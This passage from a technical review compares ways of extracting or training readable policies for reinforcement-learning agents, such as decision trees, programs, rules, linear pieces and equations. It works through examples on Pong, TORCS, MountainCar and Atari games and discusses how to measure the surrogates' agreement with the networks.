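In Atari Pong, the expert was a DQN that played from pixels and averaged a perfect score of 21 over 50 games. The tree received the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the agent's paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games, VIPER produced a tree that also scored 21. The table gives the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score.

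| Pong score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues think the difference probably comes from VIPER's accuracy in critical states. Even with VIPER, gaining the last point makes the tree six times as large, and the 769-node tree contains 384 tests.

The tree's inputs do not include the opponent's paddle. If the DQN relied on that paddle, as the agent with absolute positions did in Derstroff and colleagues' experiment, neither the tree nor its perfect score would show this.

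On cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum return of 200. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to earn a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly so that they could prove properties of them, which a later section covers. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* says that people cannot work through deep VIPER trees by hand.

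### NDPS: searching for a program

Decision trees choose from a fixed set of outputs, which suits Pong better than steering a car. In programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL), Verma and colleagues instead look for a short program. The researcher supplies a programming language and a sketch, a template that limits the search. The task is to find the program with the highest return among those that fit the sketch.

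For the racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allowed if-then branches that each contain a PID controller. This standard engineering formula steers a reading towards a target. It adds up three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the reading. The search had to find the conditions, the sensors and the numbers. On the Aalborg track it found this program for the accelerator, rewritten here in plain notation:

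```
if track position is between −0.001 and 0.001:  target = 0.44
otherwise:                                      target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − engine speed)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)
```

The program receives readings from 29 sensors but uses only two. Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.42. If the car is in the middle of the track, the error is 0.02 and the acceleration is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.08. If the car is off-centre, the error is −0.02 and the acceleration is −0.08. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term adds −0.49, which outweighs the other terms and prevents abrupt acceleration.

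Searching for such a program by return alone is hard because a small edit can change the return erratically. Neurally directed program search (NDPS) therefore uses distance from a trained network as a guide. The network first drives a lap, which provides a set of sensor histories with the network's actions. NDPS generates a pool of programs that imitate those actions, tries them on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward. In each round, the current program drives a lap and the network labels the situations it encounters, as in DAgger. NDPS then lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, fits their numbers and picks the program e that minimizes

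Σₕ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖

where h runs over the collected histories and e_N is the network. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

They tested what each part contributes by removing it. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. A dash means twelve hours of searching produced no program able to complete the race.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Expert network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
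| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS, no if-then branches | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without the network | 2:07.09 | – |
| NDPS, network's laps only | – | – |
| NDPS, no sketch | – | – |

The failure when programs learned only from the network's laps is direct evidence of compounding error, because a program had no examples to follow once it strayed from the network's line. The branches, including the test of track position, hardly matter. Allowing them saved only six seconds a lap on Aalborg and almost nothing on the other track.

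The program was 13% slower than the network on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% slower on Aalborg. Its steering varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1, compared with 0.60 for the network. On four tracks that neither had trained on, the program finished every race. The network crashed each time after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, which someone who studied the program to learn about the network would not have predicted. When Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors half the time, the network drove 21 metres along CG-Speedway-1 and the program drove 1,976.

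The search can also miss simple solutions. The best NDPS program for cart-pole scored 183 out of 200, below the network's 198 and the 195 needed to solve the task. On a similar version of the task, a VIPER decision tree that checks a single condition scored 200.

### Linear policies from stored data

VIPER and NDPS need an expert that can label new states, but sometimes only a log of the expert's behaviour is available. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) extracts a linear policy from stored episodes that include the expert's action values. Each action's score is a weighted sum of the features, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The weights show how strongly each feature favours each action.

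Their method, EXPLAIN, uses the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better action a is than the expert's usual behaviour in state s. Training maximizes

Σₛ Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a) − η Σₛ Σₐ (π(a|s) − π_E(a|s))²

over the stored states, where π is the linear policy and π_E the expert. The advantage term rewards good actions, the squared term rewards similarity to the expert, and η sets the balance. Unlike VIPER's weight, the advantage scores every action separately. With action values of 10, 9.9 and 2, the linear policy loses only 0.1 by taking the 9.9 action.

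The objective comes from a lower bound on the copy's return, but the bound is rarely informative in practice. It subtracts the squared difference between the policies, multiplied by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 495,000 for γ = 0.99. If rewards are at most 1, no discounted return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if, in every state, the two policies' action probabilities differ by less than about 0.014 in total. Dispoto and colleagues replace the constant with a small η, such as 0.01 or 0.001, and test the result experimentally.

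One test used a pendulum task with a DQN expert and 100 actions. The force was three times the sine of a number between 0 and 4π, so several actions produced nearly the same force. Cloning trains the policy to reproduce the expert's particular choice among them, whereas the advantage term scores them as equally good. With three, five or ten stored episodes and six repetitions, adding the advantage term gave a higher average return and less variation than cloning alone. Cloning alone was enough on a mountain-car task with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm.

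They also extracted a trading strategy. The expert was a set of boosted decision trees, not a neural network, and at each step it could buy one unit of an asset, sell one short or do nothing. The linear policy reduced to a simple rule. It buys when traders are offering to buy more at the best price than is on sale, and sells short when they are offering to buy less. The rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs. A standard importance measure had indicated that most of the expert's features mattered. Dispoto and colleagues interpret the rule as a pattern that this measure failed to reveal. However, a linear policy cannot represent features that matter only in combination, so the rule may be simple partly because the copy had to be linear.

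### Many linear pieces

A single linear function is too simple for most control tasks. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the state space into regions and fits a linear function in each. Each state belongs to the region with the nearest centre, so the regions form a Voronoi diagram.

The method uses 100 recorded episodes and the expert's critic, a network that estimates Q(s,a). It begins with one region and fits that region's linear function. The critic then estimates the value of the function's action in each state beyond a minimum distance from the region's centre. The method clusters the lowest-valued half or more of these states, uses the cluster centres as the centres of new regions, and refits all the functions.

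The experts were networks trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. Deproost and colleagues compared selecting new centres with the critic to selecting them at random, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Task | Expert's return | Return, critic | Return, random | Pieces, critic | Pieces, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
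| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic reduced the number of pieces by 44% to 68%, with little or no loss of return on the first three tasks. On BipedalWalker, a task with a two-legged robot, it did better than random placement but lost 28% of the expert's return. This may be partly due to how the method picks states. A state can have a low value because the robot is already falling, whatever the linear function does. VIPER avoids this problem by subtracting one value from another in the same state, so the difference reflects only how much return a wrong action would lose.

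The results are easiest to read when there are few pieces. In MountainCar, a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. One run needed only three pieces. For position x and velocity v, the piece that covers the starting area sets the force to

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

At x = −0.5 and v = 0, the force is −0.64, so the car backs up the left slope. When the car returns to the same place at v = 0.03, the same formula gives a force of 0.55, which pushes it to the right. BipedalWalker, however, has 24 state variables and four joint controls, so a policy with 117 pieces contains about 11,700 weights and constants, too many for anyone to understand by reading them.

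### Learning rules

Rules can be shorter than trees if they do not have to reproduce arbitrary choices between equally good actions. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) modifies CN2, an algorithm that builds an ordered list of if-then rules, to allow several correct actions per state. An action counts as correct if its probability is at least 90% of the most likely action's. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the top right corner, moving up and moving right are usually equally good, so two rules were enough: go right until the last column, then go up.

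This makes the description somewhat less accurate. If a network jumps with probability 0.50 and moves right with probability 0.46, the threshold is 0.45, so a rule that chooses "move right" counts as correct even though the network jumps more often.

For a level of a Super Mario game, the method produced ten rules. Seven of them make Mario jump, and another makes him move right if there is a brick and a red coin at particular positions near him. The rules summarize the most common choice, but Mario must also move right to finish the level, and the rules scored poorly when they controlled the game. Coppens and colleagues then replayed the network's policy, collected the states where each rule gave the wrong action, and used those states to split the rules into more specific ones. The refined rules scored about as well as the network over 50 episodes, but they are much less concise, and one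 has seven conditions.

Inductive logic programming can learn rules about relations between objects, whereas CN2's conditions each refer to one position on the screen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) starts with predicates written by a person, such as "there is a requested shelf in this direction at this distance". Every recorded step becomes an example that lists the true predicates, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take. A program called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules consistent with the examples.

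In a simulated warehouse, two robots with neural policies fetched requested shelves. Under one extracted rule, a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell away to the north, which makes sense. Under another, it moves forward if it is carrying a requested shelf and another robot is at any visible distance to the east. This second rule is just as readable, but it is hard to see why it should hold.

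To measure the fit, Veronese and colleagues calculated how often the rules for an action applied when a robot performed that action. This activation rate rose from around 8% early in training to almost 30% when training had converged, so the rules accounted for fewer than a third of the robots' actions. The rate was higher for loading a shelf than for moving, probably because a robot can reach the same place by many routes. Even these figures may overstate the fit, because the measure does not penalize a rule for applying when the robot did something else, so the rule "always move forward" would score 100% for moving forward.

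### What trees, rules, programs and linear pieces can express

The table compares the forms as these researchers used them.

| Form | How it picks an action | What it expresses badly | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Tests one feature at a time against a threshold | Comparisons between features, smooth control | Only what the features contain |
| Rules | Checks conditions on named objects | Arithmetic, continuous actions | None beyond the current observation |
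| Program | Combines branches with arithmetic | Anything the sketch excludes | The last five sensor readings |
| Linear pieces | Uses the weighted sum for the nearest centre | Conditions joined by "and" or "or" | Only what the features contain |

The invented Pong rule from the first section subtracts the paddle's height from the ball's and compares the difference with 0.05 and −0.05. A tree that receives the two heights separately can only approximate this rule with staircase-shaped boundaries. It could place them within 0.05 of the right height by dividing the paddle's range into ten bands with nine tests and using two more tests in each band, for a total of 29. If the perception step supplies the difference as a feature, the tree needs only two tests. The size of an extracted tree therefore depends partly on the choice of features and is a poor guide to how complicated the network's strategy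 is.

Logical rules handle a varying number of objects more easily than a decision tree over coordinates. In a driving task with up to fifteen vehicles, Veronese and colleagues could write one condition about any nearby vehicle, whereas such a tree needs separate tests for each vehicle. But the rules can use only predicates that a person has defined.

The boundaries between linear pieces depend on the units of measurement. In MountainCar, positions span 1.8 units and velocities only 0.14, so position almost entirely determines which centre is nearest. That is probably why the three regions in the example lie side by side along the position axis. Measuring velocity in smaller units would move the boundaries even if the network stayed the same.

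Memory is a harder limit. A tree can account for recent movement if its inputs include velocity, as VIPER's did in Pong, and the NDPS program stores five readings. Veronese and colleagues leave rules about sequences of events to future work. Many networks, including those of Greydanus and colleagues, have a memory layer that can keep information for much longer. Suppose such a network alternates between high and low shots in Pong. The ball and paddles may be in the same positions before both kinds of shot, so a rule based on the current state can be right only half the time. A program that stores five frames would do no better, because the previous shot was dozens of frames earlier.

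## Can the symbolic policy be learned together with the network?

The methods in the previous section start with a finished network and a fixed list of object properties, which is a handicap for agents that play from pixels. A perception module that learns only from pictures treats all objects alike, although in Pong a small error in the ball's position can lose a point, while an error in the score display is harmless. DiffSES, an earlier system for Atari games, froze its SPACE object detector before searching for a symbolic policy because SPACE was too slow to keep training. Luo and colleagues attribute a significant loss of performance to the frozen detector.

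One remedy is to train the perception module and the symbolic policy on reward at the same time, but a symbolic policy explores poorly. Early in training, an agent has to try many ways of playing, most of them bad, before it finds one worth improving, and a short equation can express few of them. Each input to the equation is one coordinate of one object, so the inputs cannot encode the complex patterns that a neural network's features can. The penalty that keeps the equation short restricts it further. INSIGHT therefore uses a neural policy, the neural actor, to play and trains the equation to imitate it. The equation then only has to represent a good policy, which is easier than representing everything the agent tries before finding it.

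### An equation built as a network

The equation has to be something that gradient descent can adjust, so INSIGHT uses an equation learner (EQL), a small neural network with ordinary algebra in place of the usual activation functions. It works in two steps:

g = Wx + b
scores = 10 × (Vf(g) + d)

x holds the 2,048 coordinates from the perception module, and W, b, V and d are adjustable numbers. The first line forms weighted sums of the coordinates. The function f squares some of these sums, cubes others, passes some through unchanged, multiplies or adds pairs, and supplies constants. INSIGHT uses four copies of each of these six operations. The second line combines the 24 results into one score per action, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

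For example, let d be the ball's height minus the paddle's, as in the invented Pong rule, and suppose training has left only these three terms:

```
down: 1.5d
stay: 0.08 − 5d²
up:   −1.5d
```

With d = 0.12, the values are 0.18, 0.008 and −0.18. Multiplying them by ten gives probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. Without the factor of ten, the probabilities would be 0.39, 0.33 and 0.27, so the paddle would move almost at random.

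Before any pruning, the first step alone has 32 weighted sums with 2,048 weights each, or 65,536 weights, which is too many to read. The sparsity penalty pushes most of them towards zero. The penalty on a weight w is |w|^½ if its size is at least 0.05. Four weights of 0.25 therefore add 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the penalty, while a single weight of 1 adds only 1, so training favors a few large weights over many small ones. The slope of the square root becomes infinite at zero, which would destabilize gradient descent, so Luo and colleagues replace the curve below 0.05 with a smooth one. They also increase the penalty's coefficient linearly from 0 to 0.001 during training, so the equation can use any coordinate at first but loses most of them later.

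An EQL network of this kind has no operator for "if". Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, since some reasoning tasks need logical operations. In Pong, the equation would have to use squares, cubes and products to approximate a rule that holds the paddle still while the ball is moving away.

### How the equation follows the neural actor

No sparsity penalty applies to the neural actor. After it has played a batch of steps, the equation learns to reproduce its probabilities in the same states by minimizing the cross-entropy

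L_ng = −Σₐ π_neural(a|s) log π_EQL(a|s)

averaged over the batch. Suppose the neural actor gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the equation gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then

L_ng = −(0.7 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.83

If the equation matched the neural actor exactly, the cross-entropy loss would still be 0.80, because the neural actor gives more than one action a nonzero probability. Only the excess of 0.03 measures the mismatch, so the loss is hard to interpret without knowing its minimum.

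A low cross-entropy also doesn't guarantee high action agreement. An equation with probabilities of 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09 has a loss of 0.96 but gives the wrong action the highest probability, while one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a higher loss of 1.00 but puts the right action first.

In the full loss in the section on perception, the cross-entropy has a weight of 1. Like the coordinate loss, it applies only in the last pass over each batch.

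The equation also influences the neural actor. Both depend on the same perception network, and the cross-entropy changes that network's weights, so training the equation to imitate also changes the features the neural actor uses. If the gradient also passes through π_neural in the formula, the effect is more direct, because the neural actor can lower the loss by becoming easier to imitate. For the equation above, the loss would reach its minimum of −log 0.6 = 0.51 if the neural actor always took the action to which the equation gives the highest probability. The formula alone doesn't show whether the gradient passes through π_neural, because programmers often hold the imitated probabilities fixed.

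This is behaviour cloning, so the equation is never trained to recover from its own mistakes, as it would be with DAgger. But the neural actor plays badly at first, which helps because the equation is also trained on many states that a skilled player would rarely reach.

### Scores on Atari games and MetaDrive

Luo and colleagues trained INSIGHT for ten million steps on each of nine Atari games, with three random seeds and the same settings for every game. The table gives average scores with standard deviations. "Neural" is an agent with the same network architecture that learns without the labelled frames, and CleanRL is a public implementation of deep reinforcement learning.

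| Game | CleanRL | Neural | INSIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 2,271 ± 107 | 3,868 ± 204 | 3,828 ± 261 |
| Breakout | 388 ± 12 | 260 ± 184 | 410 ± 11 |
| Enduro | 1,007 ± 244 | 677 ± 730 | 844 ± 214 |
| Freeway | 32.2 ± 1.1 | 28.7 ± 5.3 | 32.7 ± 0.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,237 ± 164 | 2,737 ± 562 | 3,043 ± 320 |
| Pong | 20.7 ± 0.4 | 20.4 ± 0.6 | 20.9 ± 0.1 |
| Qbert | 16,620 ± 256 | 17,879 ± 1,857 | 16,979 ± 1,936 |
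| Seaquest | 1,841 ± 17 | 1,805 ± 20 | 2,666 ± 728 |
| Space Invaders | 1,023 ± 162 | 1,185 ± 138 | 1,233 ± 141 |

INSIGHT has a higher average than Neural in seven games, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In Enduro and Breakout, Neural's standard deviation is so large that one of its three runs probably failed. CleanRL did at least as well as INSIGHT in Enduro and nearly as well in Breakout. It is fair to conclude that INSIGHT kept up with ordinary deep reinforcement learning on these games, but three seeds are too few to show that it is better.

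INSIGHT also had a head start because its labelled frames came from a neural agent that had already trained for ten million steps. Unless the frames were reused, each INSIGHT agent took about twenty million steps of play in total, compared with ten million for Neural. In an ablation that removed pretraining on those frames, INSIGHT did worse in four of five games.

Freezing the perception module after pretraining lowered the score in all five games. Refining it raised the time for policy learning only from 6.2 to 7.3 milliseconds, or about 18%. Removing the neural actor and training the equation directly on reward lowered the score in three of the five games. In the other two, the equation apparently explored well enough alone, so symbolic policies do not need a neural guide in every game.

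Another variant kept a neural actor but gave it only the predicted coordinates. After one million steps, it outscored Neural in five of nine games, including Freeway, where it scored 27.8 to Neural's 17.1. After ten million steps, it scored lower than Neural in six. Coordinates seem to help an agent learn quickly at first but limit its later performance, which fits Luo and colleagues' view that coordinates leave out information the agent needs.

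On MetaDrive, a driving simulator, Luo and colleagues report that INSIGHT outperformed the other symbolic methods. They draw the same conclusion for Atari, where Neural beat those methods by a wide margin in every game but Pong. But the comparisons between symbolic methods are uneven:

- **DiffSES** has published scores for Pong and Space Invaders. Luo and colleagues could not produce scores for the other seven games because its released code was incomplete.
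- **DSP**, which searches for equations, cannot take images as input, so they connected it to INSIGHT's pretrained perception module.
- **NUDGE**, which learns logical rules, needs a template that lists the kinds of rule it may build. Luo and colleagues adapted the template for one game, Asterix, to five others. They took the Freeway score from earlier work and had no scores for the remaining three games, because the true object positions were not available.

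A template for Asterix may fit Seaquest or Breakout poorly, in which case a low score is stronger evidence of poor adaptation than of a weakness in logical rules.

### Which actor earned the scores?

INSIGHT trains two policies that could play the game, a neural actor and an equation, and Luo and colleagues do not say outright which one produced the scores in the table. If the neural actor did, the scores don't measure how well the equation plays.

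INSIGHT probably chooses its actions with the equation rather than the neural actor. The training algorithm lists the equation and the refined perception module as its output, but not the neural actor. The EQL network is described as ending in a softmax layer, from which the agent samples its final action. The ablation without a neural actor also makes most sense as a comparison between two equations. The timings fit too, since the perception network takes 0.3 milliseconds and the equation 1.7, which add up to the 2 milliseconds per decision reported for INSIGHT. The timings are weak evidence, however, because Neural also takes 2 milliseconds and contains no equation.

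The published code for *INSIGHT* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves some doubt. In its instructions, the training command for MetaDrive switches on an option called "use_eql_actor", while the command for Atari switches on only neural guidance. The option may belong only to the MetaDrive script. But the neural actor plays all the training games in the published algorithm, so any score recorded during training would be the neural actor's.

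If the equation produced the scores, it played whole games by itself, so cloning worked well here despite the risk of compounding errors. That would be an achievement for a policy that computes actions from coordinates without any hidden neural features.

Even so, the scores cannot show that the equation plays like the neural actor. Two Pong agents can both score close to 21, one by returning every ball safely and the other with a trick shot. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the equation and the neural actor choose the same action, or give a separate score for the neural actor inside INSIGHT. The table's Neural baseline is not a substitute, because it was trained separately and no equation was fitted to its choices. A researcher could test the similarity by letting each of INSIGHT's actors play alone, then comparing the actions both would choose in the states from both sets of games.

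### Searching for equations and rules

DSP and DiffSES also produce equations, but they search for them instead of adjusting the weights of a fixed layer. In DSP (deep symbolic policy), a recurrent neural network generates expressions one symbol at a time. DiffSES uses genetic programming, which alters and recombines expressions and keeps the ones that do best. Search can find forms that INSIGHT's six operations do not cover, and it gives a finished expression at every stage, with nothing to prune afterwards. However, the search cannot easily pass corrections back to the perception module. Like INSIGHT, DSP uses a neural policy for guidance, but according to Luo and colleagues, it trains the neural and symbolic policies separately, which takes more experience.

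NUDGE learns policies made of logical rules about objects. It uses the behavior of an already trained neural agent to guide a search for promising rules. It then gives each rule a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, using PPO, to increase the reward.

Gradient descent cannot work with rules that are simply true or false, because a small change in a weight would usually have no effect. Differentiable logic instead gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. For example, a rule might be "move down if the ball is below the paddle and approaching". If "below" has a value of 0.9 and "approaching" 0.8, a common choice is to multiply them, which gives the condition a value of 0.72. With a weight of 0.5, the rule adds 0.36 to the score for moving down. If moving down turns out well, training can raise the weight slightly, which also changes the policy slightly.

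In tests on two Atari games and three environments built around logic problems, NUDGE agents were competitive with neural agents and adapted to changes in their environment. They are slower, taking 60 milliseconds per decision on Pong in Luo and colleagues' measurements, and they must be given the true object positions. But logical rules can express "if" conditions, which INSIGHT's equation lacks, and can state relations between objects directly.

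NUDGE uses a trained network to help choose its rules, then sets their weights by training on reward. This second stage doesn't keep the rules close to the network. If the network always takes a cautious route but the rules earn more reward on a risky one, the finished policy will take the risky one. The rules therefore explain NUDGE's own policy, but may not accurately describe the original network.

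### Training programs without a network to copy

It is possible to leave out the neural actor altogether. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, train a program directly on reward. Their programs are lists of the form "if this condition holds, take this action; otherwise go on to the next condition". Each condition is a weighted sum of state features compared with zero. For cart-pole, the method found

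```
if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0:  push left
otherwise:                                  push right
```

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and everything else is at zero, the sum is −0.16 − 0.33 = −0.49, so the program pushes the cart right, back under the pole. It earns the maximum score of 500.

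Hu and colleagues train such a program by gradient descent, starting with a mixture of programs of different lengths, up to a depth of six. Each length has a probability, and each condition gives more weight to one branch instead of choosing it outright. This relaxed program can learn from every step of play, but replacing the mixture with one ordinary program at the end is difficult. π-PRL, the earlier method they build on, keeps only the most likely program and trains it further. The table shows how much this can reduce the return, averaged over three runs.

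| Task | π-PRL, mixture | π-PRL, one program | π-PRL, after more training | DiPRL | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MountainCar | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 | −98.6 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 | −780 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 | −657 |

In Ant CrossMaze, a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the mixture earned 363, while the program extracted from it earned −506. The program fails at the task, so it is not a reliable explanation of how the mixture found its way through the maze.

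DiPRL avoids most of the drop by making the mixture concentrate on one program while training is still going on. It measures the spread with the entropy

H = −Σ_d p_d log p_d

where p_d is the probability of a program of depth d. Two programs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06, and with a single program it is 0. Training maximizes the return subject to a small upper limit on H, and adjusts the pressure automatically. If the pressure is too strong early on, the mixture settles on a poor program before it has tried better ones.

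Hu and colleagues prove that the probability of the discarded programs is at most H and the change in return is at most HΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest difference in value between the kept and discarded parts. With γ = 0.99 and H = 0.01, this bound equals Δ, so it is useful only if the entropy H is very small. The bound also doesn't cover the effect of turning the soft switches into hard ones, and the experiments are the only evidence that this does little harm.

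VIPER, which copied a decision tree from the PPO network, scored higher than DiPRL on MountainCar (−97.1 against −110.8) and on Acrobot, a swinging two-part pendulum (−67.8 against −79.9). DiPRL scored higher on DoorKey (0.95 against 0.55) and LunarLander (260 against 164). Copying seems to work well when a small tree can represent the network's strategy, and training directly on reward seems to work better when it cannot. Hu and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether people can understand the programs.

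*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves rule lists instead of using gradients. It starts with 200 random lists and runs each for five episodes. A list's fitness is its average return minus a penalty for each condition. The method then randomly changes and recombines the best quarter to produce the next generation. An archive keeps the best list for each combination of length and average threshold, so that short lists survive alongside longer ones that score higher.

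On cart-pole, BASIL needed five generations and under four seconds to find a rule with two conditions that scored 500. A DQN took 63 seconds to reach the same score. BASIL also outscored the DQN on MountainCar (−88.7 to −108.2) and Acrobot (−75.1 to −94.2). These figures come from single or "typical" runs, and the DQN's MountainCar score is only just past the success threshold of −110, so more training might have improved it. The PPO network in Hu and colleagues' experiments averaged −62.6 on Acrobot, clearly better than BASIL.

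BASIL's policy for MountainCar also shows that a readable policy can need some work to understand. In plain notation, with position x and velocity v, it is:

```
if v > 0:                              push right
else if 0.30 < x < 0.60 and v > −0.07: push left
else if x > 0.30:                      push right
else if x < 0.60:                      push left
else if v > −0.03:                     push right
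otherwise:                             push left
```

Shahnazari and colleagues describe this as five rules that encode momentum-based strategies, but the fifth rule can never apply. The car would have to be at 0.30 or less, because otherwise the third rule would have applied, and also at 0.60 or more, because otherwise the fourth would have. The third rule hardly ever applies either, because −0.07 is the lowest velocity the game allows and the car has reached its goal before 0.60. The remaining rules amount to a single comparison, which pushes the car right when it is moving right and left otherwise. The penalty on conditions was evidently too weak to remove the ones that have no effect, and someone who took the list literally would think that position matters.

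### What does a jointly trained policy explain?

DiPRL and BASIL end up with no neural policy, so there is no deep agent for their programs to explain. They are replacements in the sense of the first section. INSIGHT is harder to classify because it depends on which actor selects the actions.

If the equation chooses the actions and the printed version leaves out nothing important, it accurately describes how the agent turns coordinates into action probabilities. The whole system is still reasonably called a deep agent, because a deep network turns the pixels into coordinates, but only a small part of it is readable. Going by the layer sizes that Luo and colleagues list, the perception module has about 71 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the equation network before pruning. The equation can show that the paddle moves down because one coordinate is greater than another,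 but it does not explain why the perception module produced those coordinates.

If the neural actor chooses the actions, the equation is a surrogate, and its faithfulness needs testing like that of any other. It may fit better than a tree copied from the network afterwards, because both actors share a perception network that was trained to suit the equation as well. But the neural actor can use features that are not among the coordinates. If it reacted to the colour of a background, for example, the reaction could only appear in the equation as an effect of whichever coordinates changed at the same time.

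Other designs avoid having two policies that may disagree. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) builds a network whose structure corresponds to logical rules, so the trained network translates directly into a logic program. For deterministic policies, a person can edit the program and put it back into the network. Its reported performance is comparable to that of opaque networks. The network and the program are one policy in two notations, and any remaining gap between them comes from the translation. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, 2026) evolves the neural and symbolic parts of a policy together, which works even when gradients are unavailable. The median policy was almost 100% correct by the end, but training took far more computation than an ordinary network needed for similar results.

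*BlendRL* (2024) keeps both policies and takes a weighted average of their action probabilities. The logical rules are meant for planning and the network for fast reactions. Suppose the rules give "up" a probability of 0.9, the network gives it 0.2, and the network has 70% of the weight. The agent then moves up with a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. An explanation that quoted only the rules would make "up" look almost certain, so it also has to state how much weight the rules had. The network's part of the decision, which is the larger part here, still has no readable explanation.

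The main argument for joint training is that a designer who is free to choose the agent has no reason to start with an opaque one. If INSIGHT's scores came from its equation, then on these nine games the designer gives up little or no performance by choosing a partly readable agent. The argument against calling the result an explanation of a deep agent is that joint training changes the agent. A company that already relies on a trained network cannot use INSIGHT to learn why that network acted as it did, because INSIGHT produces a new agent with different perception and possibly a different strategy. The company would have to fit a surrogate to the existing network and check the surrogate against that network's actions.

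## How closely does the symbolic policy match the network's actions?

Action agreement, the basic check on a surrogate, can count some states more than others. Suppose each state s has a weight d(s), and the weights add up to 1. The agreement between the surrogate π_S and the network π_N is then

A_d = Σₛ d(s) · 1[π_S(s) = π_N(s)]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. With equal weights, this is simply the share of states with a match. Many papers call it fidelity.

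### Agreement on which states?

To explain how the network normally plays, a researcher lets it play and counts how often the symbolic policy chooses the same action in the states the network visits. Agreement on the states reached when the symbolic policy plays, as in DAgger, matters mainly for judging it as a replacement for the network. Agreement on unusual states, such as random positions or games with an object hidden, matters for predicting what the network will do when conditions change.

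Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, extracted logic programs from networks and computed agreement exactly for one small task. The agent had to carry a key to a door between two rooms, and there were only 16,944 reachable states, so a program could label them all. The weights were the discounted visit frequencies

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps have 63% of the total weight, and a mistake at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start. An unweighted count of mistakes over recorded states would count both equally.

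In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) instead compared the actions of decision trees and a DQN on a grid of states. For mountain-car, the grid combined 100 positions with 100 velocities, giving 10,000 states. For cart-pole, it used ten values of each of the four state variables. A cart-pole episode starts with the pole almost upright and the cart near the centre, and a good policy keeps them there, so many of the grid's states seldom occur in play. Dahlin and colleagues suggest this as a reason why agreement on the grid did not clearly track the return of some of their trees.

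A surrogate that closely matches the network in familiar states may not match it elsewhere. In a second key-and-door task, Garrido-Merchán fitted surrogates on 8 × 8 grids and tested them on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids. Decision trees that used absolute cell coordinates did well at the original size but earned nothing at the other two. A program of nine logical clauses about relations between objects earned 0.95 and 0.99 at those sizes, close to the network's return. Since the network still did well there, the trees must have stopped matching its actions.

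### Errors in the states that matter

Suppose a recording has 1,000 states, of which 900 are routine and 100 are critical. If the surrogate matches the network in 99% of the routine states but only 60% of the critical ones, it matches in 891 + 60 = 951 states. The overall agreement is 95.1%, even though the surrogate chooses a different action in 40% of the critical states.

Weighting each state by its importance w(s) makes these errors more visible:

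A_w = Σₛ w(s) · 1[π_S(s) = π_N(s)] / Σₛ w(s)

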